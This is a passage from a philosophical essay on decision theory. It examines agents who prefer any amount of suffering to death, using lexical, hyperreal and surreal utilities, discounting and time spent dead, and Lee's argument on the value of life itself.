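Under independence, only a move's direction determines whether it is an improvement. Mixing both lotteries with a third shortens the move between them and shifts it elsewhere on the paper without turning it, and independence requires the agent's preference to stay the same. By transitivity, two improvements in a row add up to an improvement. The reverse of an improvement makes things worse. All the improving directions therefore fit on one side of some straight line, possibly with some of them along the line itself.

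The distance from this line gives a utility function, since no improvement lowers it. If the agent is indifferent to all moves along the line, as continuity guarantees, this one utility function is enough. Otherwise the agent prefers one direction along the line to the other, and that direction gives a second utility function for breaking ties.

For the life-first agent, the line is vertical. The agent prefers any move to the left, however much agony it adds, because it lowers the chance of death. Between points on the same vertical line, where the chance of death is equal, the agent prefers the lower one, which has less agony.

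With more outcomes, the sheet of paper becomes a space with more dimensions, but each step of the argument uses up at least one of them. Blume and colleagues sketch a proof along these lines and conclude that an agent with n possible outcomes needs a list of at most n − 1 utility functions. This limit doesn't apply if there are infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible length of agony. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, points out that Hausner's method then generally yields an infinite list and doesn't show how long a list the agent needs. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a more direct derivation. The life-first agent still needs only two utility functions, because their preferences among survivable outcomes satisfy continuity.

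Hausner's theorem implies that an agent who rejects continuity but keeps the other three axioms must give some consideration absolute priority over another. Such an agent can't hold both that death matters infinitely more than agony and that enough agony would outweigh a small risk of death.

Much the same holds if we also give up completeness. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove that independence still leads to lexical lists, but the agent may need several lists, and prefers one lottery to another only if all the lists agree. Their later paper, *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), describes someone who finds fame and love only roughly comparable, but values both infinitely more than money. Similarly, a person might be unable to say whether a year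 of physical agony is worse than a year of despair, and still put avoiding death ahead of avoiding either.

### Why one real number is not enough

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent a lexical ordering like the life-first agent's. This rules out expected utility and any more complicated function that ranks lotteries by giving each one a single real number.

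For each risk of death r between 0 and 1, consider two lotteries, one in which the survivors have no agony and one in which they have a year of it. Suppose some function gives every lottery a real number, with higher numbers for better lotteries. For each r, there is a gap between the numbers for its two lotteries. Gaps for different values of r can't overlap, because both lotteries with the smaller risk of death rank above both lotteries with the larger one. Every gap contains a fraction, as every stretch of the number line does, so there must be at least as many fractions as values of r. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such function exists.

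This argument does not apply to the ranking of sure outcomes, because that ranking contains only one such sequence of agonies, with death below it. The problem arises from having a separate sequence for every possible risk.

A large enough finite disutility of death is also sufficient for an agent whose risks are always whole multiples of one trillionth. If agony of duration s has a utility of −s/(s+1) and death has a utility of minus ten trillion, the agent will avoid any added risk of death however long the agony lasts. But the life-first preference under risk applies to *any* added probability of death, and real-valued utilities cannot represent that.

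### Death as an infinite number that obeys arithmetic

With hyperreal numbers, each outcome can again be assigned a single number. The hyperreals include all the real numbers, infinite numbers larger than every real, and infinitesimals greater than zero but smaller than every positive real. They obey ordinary arithmetic, so if H is infinite, H + 1 is larger than H, half of H is smaller, and H − H is 0.

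Let death have a utility of −H, where H is infinite, and s years of agony a utility of −s. If two lotteries differ in their chance of death by any real amount, that amount multiplied by H is infinite and outweighs any finite difference in expected agony. If the chances of death are equal, the terms containing H cancel, and the agent chooses the lottery with less expected agony. So this agent makes the same choices as one who uses pairs, as long as all probabilities are real numbers and all agony is finite.

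The two representations differ only in notation. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, work with sums of powers of an infinitesimal ε, such as 3/ε + 5 + 2ε. They compare two sums by the first power of ε whose coefficients differ. If H is 1/ε, the utility −0.01H − 19.8 is such a sum, with the pair of coefficients (−0.01, −19.8). Their central theorem covers far longer lists, including infinite ones, and turns each list into a single number in a system that extends the reals.

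Suppose option A means 1,000 years of agony and a 1.0 in a million risk of death, while option B means no agony and a 1.1 in a million risk of death. The expected agony in A is 999.999 years, because there is a one-in-a-million chance of being dead instead.

| Utility of death | Utility of s years of agony | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, −s) | (−0.000001, −999.999) | (−0.0000011, 0) | A |
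| −H | −s | −0.000001H − 999.999 | −0.0000011H | A |
| −100 billion | −s | −100,999.999 | −110,000 | A |
| −1 billion | −s | −1,999.999 | −1,100 | B |
| −2 | −s/(s+1) | about −0.999 | −0.0000022 | B |
| −∞ | −s | −∞ | −∞ | no preference |

If utilities are real numbers and agony is valued at −s, the agent switches to A when death is as bad as 9,999,990,000 (roughly ten billion) years of agony, because the extra one-in-ten-million risk of death is then exactly as bad as the agony in A. If the two risks were closer together, say 1.0 and 1.0000001 in a million, death would have to be as bad as ten thousand trillion years of agony before the agent chose A. The lexical and hyperreal agents choose A however small the difference in risk is.

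Choosing A means accepting near-certain agony for a thousand years to avoid one additional chance in ten million of dying, and most people would think it a terrible choice. The pair (−1, 0) describes someone who would choose A and avoids the absurd ties that come with minus infinity, but it gives nobody a reason to choose A.

### What an infinite number adds

Hyperreal utilities and lexical pairs can lead to different choices when probabilities are infinitesimal. The agent who assigns death a utility of −H will accept any chance of death below 20/H to escape twenty years of agony, because a chance of exactly 20/H lowers expected utility by 20, as much as the agony does. An agent who uses lexical pairs and allows infinitesimal probabilities would still compare chances of death first, and refuse. So if "any added probability" includes infinitesimal ones, the hyperreal agent doesn't quite have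 the life-first preference under risk.

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) describes a case in which infinitesimal chances seem natural. Someone offers Rene a free ticket in a fair lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the winner gets ten dollars. Rene would rather have the ticket than not, but wouldn't pay any amount for it. Her chance of winning must be above zero for the ticket to be worth having, and below every positive real number for it not to be worth paying anything for.

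Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, a system that John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Conway builds each number by placing it between two sets of numbers he has already built. The simplest number above every whole number is infinite, and he calls it ω. The simplest number above 0 but below 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on is the infinitesimal 1/ω. Like the hyperreals, the surreals obey ordinary arithmetic, so ω − 1 is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

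Chen and Rubio prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for surreal utilities, with a weaker continuity axiom. If an agent prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one, but its probabilities may be surreal. If death has utility −ω, the agent is indifferent between A(20) and a lottery with a 20/ω chance of death and otherwise no agony. This agent violates the ordinary continuity axiom but satisfies the surreal one. It is doubtful that this makes the agent more rational, since they still refuse exactly the same risks with real-number probabilities.

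Surreal utilities also allow expected utilities to be calculated when some outcomes are infinitely good. Chen and Rubio consider coin tosses that pay ω, an infinite surreal number, on heads and lose ω on tails. A fair coin has an expected utility of 0, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.8ω, and one that lands tails nine times in ten has −0.8ω. If the outcomes were instead valued at plus and minus infinity, all three expected utilities would be undefined. With surreal utilities, an agent who believes in heaven can therefore weigh the chance of it against the chance of being dead with no afterlife, provided they can say how good heaven is relative to how bad death is.

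Infinite suffering also becomes comparable with death, whereas the original pairs had no entry for infinite agony. If death has utility −H, agony lasting H/2 years is better than death, and agony lasting 2H years is worse. Preferring every finite agony to death doesn't settle how endless agony compares with death, so anyone using this system has to decide that too.

The choice of H is arbitrary, because the agent's choices among finite agonies at real-number risks don't determine it. H, 2H, H² and the square root of H are all infinite, and all lead to the same choices. But the size of H matters when the agony is endless or the risk is infinitesimal. Suppose that endless agony counts as ω years of agony. It is better than death if death is at −ω², but infinitely worse than death if death is at minus the square root of ω. Now suppose that an operation would spare a patient twenty years of agony,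 with a 1/ω chance of killing them. If death is at −ω, the risk is equivalent to one year of agony, so the patient accepts. If death is at −ω², the risk is equivalent to ω years, so the patient refuses.

Even counting endless agony as ω years is questionable. Someone who has a painless year before an eternity of agony seems to escape one year of it, which suggests a total of ω − 1. But the agony after that year still lasts an eternity, which suggests ω. Anyone who wants to describe only the preference for finite agony over death can avoid these decisions by using the pair.

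### The integers and the reals

The forum commenter who preferred hell to ceasing to exist had to explain how one negative infinity could be worse than another. He compared ceasing to exist to the set of real numbers, and eternal torture to the set of integers. Another user doubted that comparing set sizes would work and suggested surreal numbers instead.

Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than integers, so some infinite sets are larger than others. Mathematicians call the sizes of sets cardinal numbers. If all outcomes are certain, these numbers work well enough as labels for how bad each outcome is. Ceasing to exist gets the larger infinity, eternal torture gets the smaller one, and any finite suffering gets a finite number, which is the order the commenter wanted.

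But utilities also have to be added and multiplied by probabilities, and infinite cardinal numbers are poorly suited to this. Chen and Rubio explain that when at least one of two cardinal numbers is infinite, their sum is the larger of the two, and so is their product if neither is zero. Adding ten thousand to an infinite cardinal, or doubling it, therefore leaves it unchanged. Subtracting an infinite cardinal from itself has no definite answer, because removing all the integers from the integers leaves nothing, while removing only the even ones leaves infinitely many. So a one-in-a-million chance of ceasing to exist would be no better than certainty, just as with minus infinity, and eternal torture would be no worse with an extra century of it at the start.

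The size of a set also doesn't measure suffering. If time is continuous, an hour of torture contains as many instants as an eternity of it, because both sets are the same size as the set of real numbers. Counting instants would therefore make an hour and an eternity of torture equally bad.

The commenter apparently meant that ceasing to exist is infinitely worse than eternal torture, which is already infinitely bad. A list with three entries can express this. Ceasing to exist is (−1, 0, 0), eternal torture is (0, −1, 0), and s years of torture are (0, 0, −s). In surreal numbers, they could be −ω², −ω and −s. Making ceasing to exist only twice as bad as eternal torture would not be enough. If the values were −2ω and −ω, the commenter would accept almost a 50 per cent chance of ceasing to exist to avoid certain eternal torture.

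Someone who follows the three-part list would choose certain, eternal torture over a one-in-a-billion chance of ceasing to exist, which he may not have intended. Three ordinary real numbers would have been enough for the certain outcomes he discussed.

### Lehmann's patient

Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* keeps infinite utilities but changes how the agent compares them. For the dying patient who would choose surgery at any chance of success, Lehmann assigns infinite utility to a long life and finite utilities to both kinds of early death. One positive utility counts as larger than another only if the difference between them is more than an infinitesimal fraction of the larger one. So 2 counts as larger than 1 and, for an infinite H, 2H counts as larger than H, but H + 1 does not.

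Suppose the long life is worth an infinite amount H, dying within weeks 2, and dying on the operating table 1. An operation with any positive real chance of success has infinite expected utility, so it beats waiting. This violates continuity, which requires some positive chance of success small enough to make waiting better.

Independence fails too. Two operations might each offer a 50 per cent chance of the long life. If the operation fails, the patient dies within weeks in the first case and on the table in the second. The expected utilities are H/2 + 1 and H/2 + 0.5. The difference is an infinitesimal fraction of either, so the patient is indifferent between the operations, despite preferring a few more weeks to immediate death when those are the only two outcomes. In Lehmann's terms, the long life *overrides* the few weeks. His weaker independence axiom allows an agent to ignore a difference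 between two outcomes only when they are mixed with a third that overrides the better of them.

This indifference is less convincing here than in Lehmann's example of the magazine and the week in Hawaii, since a dying person might have a lot to do in a few weeks. A patient with a lexical utility would also accept the operation at any chance of success, but would use the extra weeks to break the tie.

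Lehmann also defends infinite utilities against an argument by the economist Robert Aumann, who thought that utilities must have an upper limit. Otherwise, however small the probability, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, and die if they lose. Lehmann replies that this counts only against utilities without a maximum. A long and happy life can have infinite utility and still be the best possible outcome. Similarly, if death is infinitely bad and nothing is worse, then no outcome is so terrible that a person should choose certain death to avoid a tiny risk of it.

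But the theory as it stands doesn't fit the life-first agent. Lehmann gives up only the half of continuity that his patient rejects, which requires surgery to be worse than waiting if its chance of success is small enough. His axioms still require that surgery be better than twenty years of agony if the risk of death is small enough, and the life-first agent in the surgeon's office denies this.

His main theorem covers only positive utilities, but his way of comparing them extends to negative ones, so we can set death at −H and agony at −s. Like the lexical agent, the agent then prefers a 1 per cent chance of death to a 99 per cent chance, and chooses option A over option B. But if two options carry the same one-in-a-billion chance of death and one adds twenty years of agony, the agent is indifferent between them, because twenty is an infinitesimal fraction of a billionth of H. An agent who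 puts life first but still takes painkillers cares about that difference, and the lexical pair preserves it.

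## Whether the priority attaches to dying at all, dying soon or time spent dead

The standard choice leaves out everything after a set period, but an agent who survives that period will still die someday. Someone who ranks death below any finite suffering therefore has to say whether they most want to avoid ever being dead, dying soon, having a short life, or spending time dead. Agents who agree that death is infinitely worse than suffering will choose differently depending on their answer, and some of their choices are absurd.

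### Ever being dead

Suppose the agent most wants to avoid ever being dead. If they are certain to die eventually, the probability of this is 1 whatever they do. A lexical or hyperreal utility then ranks their options only by expected suffering. An agent who counted nothing but death and suffering would therefore choose an immediate, painless death over ten years of life with one afternoon of toothache, despite regarding death as infinitely bad.

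This is the opposite of what people who cling to life want, so it counts against this reading of the life-first preference. Maecenas, who asked only for a little more time, can't have meant his preference this way. An agent who also cared about friends, work and good weather could use those to break the ties. But they would then weigh the goods of life against its suffering, as most people do, and enough suffering would make them prefer death.

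The same problem affects a claim about welfare. The philosopher David Benatar holds that death is bad in large part because it annihilates the person who dies. *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You* objects that it would then be prudent to accept real pain to avoid annihilation, even if the extra life were not at all good for the person. But a mortal can only postpone annihilation. If annihilation is equally bad whenever it comes, its badness is no reason to accept even a minute of pain to postpone it.

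### Dying soon

A patient has exactly ten years to live. An operation would increase this to twelve years, but has a 1 per cent chance of killing them immediately. If their priority is to avoid dying within the next year, they refuse, because the operation raises that risk from zero to 1 per cent. They would also refuse if it offered a thousand extra years.

Whether the patient accepts the operation depends on the length of the period. If their priority is to survive the next eleven years, they accept, since without the operation they will certainly die in that time. If it is to survive the next twenty, they will die within the period either way, and the options tie again. The life-first preference doesn't determine which period to use. A period that moves forward with the patient also leads to predictable regret. A patient whose priority is always to survive the next twelve months will refuse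 the operation, but nine and a half years later they will be certain to die within twelve months and will wish they had taken the 1 per cent risk.

Some real patients lean towards refusing surgery that carries an immediate risk of death. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer, for whom surgery carried that risk but might offer a longer life expectancy than radiation. The patients were quite averse to the risk, and radiotherapy appeared to suit several of them better once the researchers combined their attitudes with the survival data. But according to *Risk acceptance and risk aversion* (2004), people who will soon die of progressive lung cancer and have no other hope of a cure will take extremely high risks of dying from an operation.

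An aversion to early death need not be absolute. In a choice experiment with 97 patients, *Patients’ Preferences for Surgical Management of Esophageal Cancer* estimated that they would on average give up 3.9 percentage points of five-year survival to reduce the risk of dying in hospital by 2.5 points. A patient who gave absolute priority to surviving the hospital stay would give up any amount of later survival, but these patients had a finite exchange rate. The estimate's confidence interval, from 0.6 to 7.3 points, includes an even exchange of 2.5 points for 2.5 points.

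### Living as long as possible

A patient who puts expected length of life first accepts the operation, because a 99 per cent chance of twelve years gives an expected 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 years, which is more than ten. They would accept any risk of immediate death below one in six. They still put life before suffering, because they would accept any amount of agony to gain one expected minute of life.

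Doctors have long used measures that correspond to these two priorities. Pauker and McNeil (1981) mention the five-year survival rate and life expectancy as traditional measures of a treatment's effectiveness, and point out that both ignore what the patient prefers. The survival rate suits a patient whose priority is surviving the next five years, and life expectancy suits one who wants the longest expected life. Doubilet and McNeil (1982) calculated that surgery for stomach cancer increased life expectancy for average patients up to the age of 80 but made no difference at 90. A patient who puts life expectancy first would therefore have the operation at 80, and at 90 would choose whichever option involved less suffering.

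Many people may not have settled on either priority. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that surgery became substantially more attractive relative to radiation when people saw the outcomes as life expectancies instead of cumulative probabilities.

Putting expected length of life first also has strange consequences when very long lives are possible. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies expected length of life by 9.99, so an agent who puts expected length first accepts them all. After 50,000 trades, the agent has given up a certain year of life for a ticket with less than a one in a billion trillion chance of working, and will almost certainly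 die that night.

Even if extra years matter less and less to them, some agents will keep trading away their chance of survival if the offer is generous enough. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, each trade cuts the chance of survival by a millionth of its value, but replaces a lifespan of T years with one of 10ᵀ years. An agent who values only the logarithm of their lifespan keeps accepting, and ends up with a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of surviving the next hour. Yudkowsky admits that the dilemma confuses him.

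An upper limit on the value of a long life stops the trades. Suppose that a life of T more years has a value of T/(T + 100), and that the agent maximises the expectation of this value before considering suffering. They accept the patient's operation and the devil's first five trades, which leave them with a 99.5 per cent chance of living a hundred thousand years. They turn down a million years because the gain isn't worth the extra 0.1 per cent risk. This policy is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but it leads to a much better outcome for someone who wants to live.

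### Time spent dead

People sometimes fear death because it lasts so long. The Roman poet Lucretius argued in *De Rerum Natura* (Leonard's 1916 translation) that living longer does not shorten the time spent dead. However many generations a man outlives, "Eternal death shall there be waiting still", and someone who died yesterday will be dead for no less time than someone who died months ago. If time never ends, Lucretius is right about the totals, because a person who dies at thirty and one who dies at ninety will both be dead for an infinite time. An agent who compared only these totals would find every option tied, and would again choose by comparing the suffering in each.

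But two infinite totals can differ by a finite amount. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) compares Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Both will be dead for ever, but Keats lost many years that Tolstoy had, so in a clear sense his loss was greater. Nagel adds that mathematicians don't usually compare infinite quantities in this sense. Beckstead and Thomas mention a similar comparison between gambles. The Petrograd gamble always pays one unit more than the coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff. It seems clearly better, though its expected payoff is also infinite.

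We can compare the patient's options by counting the expected time spent dead up to some distant date and checking whether the difference approaches a fixed value as the date moves further away. Over the next hundred years, a patient who refuses the operation spends 90 years dead. One who accepts has a 1 per cent chance of spending 100 years dead and a 99 per cent chance of spending 88, for an expected total of 88.12 years. The operation therefore reduces the expected time spent dead by 1.88 years. The reduction is the same over a thousand years or a million, and it equals the gain in expected length of life. So an agent who minimises time spent dead by comparing differences makes the same choice as one who maximises expected length of life.

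Nagel would say that the length of a life matters. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare hasn't had more of the evil of death than Proust just because he has been dead longer. On Nagel's view, people object to losing life, and being dead is not itself a harm that grows with time.

Others care about when the end comes as well as how much life they get. A review of Frances Kamm's *Almost Over* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her "Limbo Man", who wants to delay the end of his existence for as long as possible. He might choose to live for five years, be frozen for three hundred and then live for five more, rather than live for ten years without a break. Both plans contain ten years of waking life, so someone who cared only about the amount of waking life would be indifferent between them.

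### A finite yearly cost of being dead

Comparing differences also leads to a simple utility function for the life-first preference, without infinite numbers or lexical lists. Suppose each year of being dead has disutility d for the agent, and each year of agony has disutility a. The agent can die now, or live through N years of agony and then die.

During the first N years, being dead costs dN and agony costs aN. After that the agent is dead in either case, so the later costs are the same and cancel. Living through the agony is therefore better by

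dN − aN = (d − a)N.

This is positive exactly when d is greater than a, whatever N is. If a year of being dead is even slightly worse for the agent than a year of agony, they will prefer agony to death whether the agony lasts ten years or ten billion.

Discounting doesn't change this. Suppose that a cost t years in the future counts for only e^(−ρt) of its full size, where ρ is the discount rate. The difference is then

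(d − a)(1 − e^(−ρN))/ρ,

which is also positive exactly when d is greater than a. All the totals are now finite too. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, d = 2 and a = 1, dying now has a total cost of about 66.7, while twenty years of agony followed by death costs about 51.6.

But the agent must discount being dead and agony at the same rate. If they discount being dead at 10 per cent a year and agony at 1 per cent, then with the same d and a they prefer ten years of agony to dying now, but prefer dying now to twenty years of agony.

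Discounting also gives a mortal agent who dreads only the moment of annihilation a reason to postpone it. If annihilation has a one-time disutility of M, postponing it by N years at a discount rate of ρ reduces the agent's discounted disutility by M(1 − e^(−ρN)). The reduction would be the same if being dead had a disutility of ρM a year instead. At a rate of 3 per cent, a one-time disutility of 100 is equivalent to a yearly disutility of 3, and the agent has the life-first preference if a year of agony has a disutility of less than 3.

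The earlier agent, whose disutility of agony was unbounded, preferred death to a long enough agony only because the disutility of death was fixed. Here the disutility of being dead also grows with time, so the disutility of agony never reaches it.

An agent with these yearly disutilities has the life-first preference under certainty but not under risk. Suppose they face N years of agony, and an operation would make those years painless but might kill them at once, with probability r. Refusing has a disutility of aN from agony, and accepting has an expected disutility of rdN from time spent dead, so they accept if r is less than a/d. They accept any risk below 50 per cent if being dead is twice as bad as agony, and any risk below one in a million if it is a million times as bad. N makes no difference because it multiplies both sides.

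Doubling the length of the agony also doubles the time the agent would otherwise spend dead, but doubling its intensity does not change the disutility of being dead. For any finite d, a sufficiently intense agony has a yearly disutility above d, and the agent would rather die now than go through even a minute of it before dying. Someone who would accept agony of *every* intensity must therefore have an infinite or lexically prior d, unless there is a limit to how bad a year of agony can be. If human nervous systems can produce only so much pain, a finite d above that limit is enough.

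"Any finite amount of suffering, however large" can refer to suffering of any length or of any intensity. Someone who would accept any length of a given agony rather than die needs only to think that being dead is slightly worse than that agony. Accepting any intensity commits them to a much stronger claim.

### Quentin Smith's argument

The infinite time spent dead seems to offer a more direct argument for infinite disutility. In *Moral realism and infinite spacetime imply moral nihilism*, the philosopher Quentin Smith (2003) reasons that his life can contain only a finite number of units of value, while his state of being dead will last for an infinite time. If that state has even one unit of value at each time, the total is aleph-zero, the size of the set of whole numbers. He concludes that being dead is infinitely more valuable than being alive. This value is positive and belongs to the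 matter that once made up his body. A life-first agent could make the value negative instead and argue that if being dead is even slightly bad at each time, it is infinitely bad overall.

But the life-first preference depends on whether a year of being dead is worse than a year of agony, not on whether the total disutility of death is infinite. Suppose that being dead has a disutility of 1 a year and agony has a disutility of 10. Being dead for ever then has an infinite total disutility, but going through twenty years of agony first would make things worse by 180, so the agent would rather die now. An infinite total is also unnecessary, because the agent who discounts at 3 per cent has the life-first preference with finite totals.

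Taken at face value, the infinite total also removes any reason to postpone death. Smith accepted, on similar grounds, that nothing anyone does makes a moral difference. Almeida (2010), in *Two Challenges to Moral Nihilism*, reconstructs his argument from the premises that everything has value, even empty space, and that the universe is infinite in space and future time. Its total value is therefore infinite, and no finite change affects it. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, describes how the same problem threatens several popular moral theories.

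Almeida replies with the example of an infinite series of walls, each half as thick as the last, which all fit on a two-mile road. Each wall has one unit of value, and nothing else has any. A bulldozer knocks them down one after another. According to Smith, destroying any one wall makes no difference, since infinitely many remain. Almeida argues that, by transitivity, destroying all of them would then make no difference either, which is plainly false because nothing of value would be left.

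This inference doesn't work. Transitivity connects the first world to any world that the bulldozer reaches after finitely many walls, but the world with no walls comes only after infinitely many. Smith's arithmetic is consistent here but too coarse to be useful, and the same is true when it is applied to deaths. Postponing death by one year or a thousand doesn't change the infinite total, although never dying would reduce it to zero.

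Smith's argument also depends on time never ending. He cites 1998 observations of distant supernovae as evidence that the universe will expand for ever. If time does end, being dead has only a finite total disutility. Comparing disutility per year avoids this problem, because everything after the agony cancels out, whether it lasts for a century or for ever.

The disutility d can't measure how badly things are going for a dead person, because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), it makes no more sense to ask how well off someone is while they are a corpse than to ask how well off a bag of concrete is. It can measure how strongly a living agent wants not to be dead, or it can measure the value of life itself, since subtracting d for every year dead ranks lives in the same order as adding d for every year alive.

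### If life could be endless

An agent who might never die faces different choices. To have any chance of living for ever, they need a yearly risk of death that shrinks fast enough. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, they have about a 98 per cent chance of never dying. If they didn't age but faced the same risk of a fatal accident every year, even one in a billion, their probability of surviving for ever would be zero.

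Nobody has a body like that, but it may be hard to rule out the possibility completely. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a charity that researches how minds might run on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing valuable life to continue indefinitely. Someone who thinks they might benefit from something similar can't assign a probability of exactly 1 to being dead some day.

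Suppose such an agent must choose between a thousand painless years for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of endless life, with death today otherwise. If they most want to avoid ever being dead, their options no longer tie, and they take the gamble because it is their only chance of succeeding. An agent who puts expected length of life first also takes it, since the gamble's expected length of life is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas show that this doesn't depend on calculating with infinity. If an agent would give up a thousand certain years for a one-in-a-billion chance of some enormous but finite lifespan, they should also do so for the same chance of living for ever, which is better.

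An agent whose priority is not dying this year takes the thousand years. They would also turn down a near certainty of endless life if it added a one-in-a-billion risk of dying today. An agent who assigns a disutility to each year spent dead takes the gamble if they don't discount the future, although the gamble reduces their expected time spent dead only over periods longer than a trillion years. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, they take the thousand years, because all of eternity then counts for no more than about 33 undiscounted years.

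Yearly disutilities also settle the comparison between endless agony and death, which the lexical pair (−1, 0) left open. If a year spent dead is worse than a year of agony (d > a), the advantage of agony over death, (d − a)N, keeps growing as N increases, so the agent prefers even endless agony to death. For this agent, the same attitude explains both preferring ten more years of agony to death and preferring hell to ceasing to exist, as the forum commenter does.

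Philosophers dispute whether anyone has reason to want endless life, even if it is painless. Nagel suggests that if there is no limit to the amount of life it would be good to have, a bad end may be in store for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams disagreed. He thought that people want to go on living because of desires that aren't conditional on their being alive, such as a father's desire to give his daughter a good start. In an endless life, he argued, these desires would eventually run out, leaving only boredom. New desires might replace them, but Williams doubted that a life built around new desires would serve the aims that make a person want to survive now. Critics reply that people can welcome gradual changes in what they care about.

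If Williams is right, the yearly disutility of being dead, d, would fall as the agent's reasons for living faded, and the life-first preference could fail even for finite suffering. Suppose d starts at twice the yearly disutility of agony and falls steadily to zero over a thousand years. After five hundred years, each further year of agony is worse than a year spent dead. Over the thousand years the two totals are equal, and any longer agony is worse than dying at the start.

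## Whether being alive is worth more than anything a life contains

An agent can prefer any amount of agony to death without giving a reason. But someone who claims that twenty years of agony would be *better for them* than death needs a reason, since those years contain nothing they would otherwise want. The most direct reason is that being alive is good for a person whatever else is happening to them, and good enough to outweigh any suffering.

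### Life as a container

In the later version of his essay *Death*, Nagel holds that if we set aside everything that makes a life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". He attributes this value to experience itself, whatever it contains, so a life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. He doesn't think mere bodily survival has this value, since almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma for twenty years before dying.

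This passage is not in the original essay, where Nagel described perception, desire, activity and thought as great benefits in themselves but conceded that enough particular evils could perhaps outweigh them. He kept that concession in the later version, so he gives the life-first preference only limited support.

Shelly Kagan, in *Death* (2012), classifies such views by treating a life as a container. On a neutral container theory, only the contents count, while on a valuable container theory, being alive also adds something to the total. A valuable container theory is modest if bad enough contents can still make a person better off dead, and fantastic if no contents ever could. Nagel's theory is modest. If the life-first preference is turned into a claim about welfare, it requires either a fantastic theory or a modest one with some limit on how bad the contents can get.

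Few philosophers have claimed that being alive is worth more than anything a life contains. Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, reads Bernard Schumacher as suggesting that almost any life is worth living, however terrible, while Uriah Kriegel claims this only for moderately bad lives. Lee thinks life itself has no value.

### Lee's argument

Lee assumes that the value of a life to the person living it is the sum of two real numbers, one for its contents and one for life itself. The contents include pleasure, knowledge, satisfied desires and their opposites. A life is worth living if the sum is above zero. He then asks how the value of life itself could depend on the length of the life, and argues that every answer has consequences nobody should accept.

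Lee tests the answers on imaginary lives. Paradise is an excellent life of normal length. Eternity never ends but is empty, a neutral experience of grey with no pleasure, pain, desire, knowledge or friendship. Swift Hell is one minute of appalling suffering. Lee finds it highly plausible that Paradise is better than Eternity and that Swift Hell is not worth living. He also uses a Bad Life of 73 years, roughly the world's life expectancy in 2020. Its contents are bad overall, but those who think life itself is good regard it as just barely worth living.

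The obvious proposal is that the value of life itself is proportional to its length. Nagel seems to have this in mind when he says that more life is better than less. But then Eternity has infinite value and Paradise only finite value, so Eternity is better. It would also be better than an excellent life of 999,999,999,999,999 years. The argument also works for finite lives. If each year of being alive is worth 2 and the contents of each year in Paradise are worth 10, then 73 years of Paradise are worth 876, and an empty life of 439 years is worth more, at 878.

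Suppose instead that life itself has the same value, b, however long it lasts. Eternity is then worth only b, and Paradise is better. But b must be large enough to outweigh 73 years of bad contents in the Bad Life. Lee then imagines Swift Hell, a one-minute life with the same total badness. On this view Swift Hell is worth living, although its suffering is about 38 million times as intense as the average badness of the Bad Life, since 73 years contain 38,368,800 minutes.

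A natural compromise is to let the value of life itself rise with length but level off. Lee uses the formula cT/(T + n), where T is the life's length in years, c is the upper limit, and n is the number of years needed to reach half of c. If n is very large, the value rises almost in proportion to length, and Eternity becomes a problem again. If n is very small, even a minute of life has nearly the full value, and Swift Hell becomes a problem. Lee tries n = 73 and adds two more lives. The contents of the Good Life are exactly as good as those of the Bad Life are bad, and Short Hell is a year of suffering that is barely worth living. In the table, ε is a tiny positive amount.

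| Life | Length | Value of life itself | Value of contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternity | endless | c | 0 | c |
| Good Life | 73 years | c/2 | c/2 − ε | c − ε |
| Bad Life | 73 years | c/2 | −c/2 + ε | ε |
| Short Hell | 1 year | c/74 | −c/74 + ε | ε |

On this view, Eternity is slightly better than the Good Life, and Short Hell is worth living even though its contents are nearly twice as bad per year as those of the Bad Life (c/74 compared with c/146). Lee finds both results implausible. He adds that a life of 100,000 years, slightly less bad per year than the Bad Life, would not be worth living. Its contents would be bad to the extent of almost 685c, and life itself can never contribute more than c. Someone who thought that life at that level was worth living would have to say that it stops being so if it lasts long enough.

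These results are less damaging than the names of the lives suggest. If the Bad Life is only mildly bad, then Short Hell is a year about twice as bad as a year of the Bad Life, and its name overstates how bad it is. The Good Life is then only mildly good, and it isn't obvious that it must be better than an endless life. Lowering n to 20 makes the Good Life worth about 1.57c, well above Eternity, but it also makes Short Hell 4.4 times as bad per year as the Bad Life. Someone who already believes that life itself is good might accept that.

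Eternity is also a poor test of Nagel's view. Nagel counts desire, activity and thought among the basic goods of being alive, but Lee has removed desire and apparently most of the rest. A fairer test would be an endless life full of wanting, doing and thinking in which the pleasures and pains cancel out. Many people would still choose Paradise, but the choice would be much closer than in Lee's version.

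Anyone who wants to justify the life-first preference must hold that the value of life itself outweighs *terrible* contents. This makes Lee's argument harder to answer, because Short Hell is then nearly twice as bad as something already terrible.

### If life and suffering level off together

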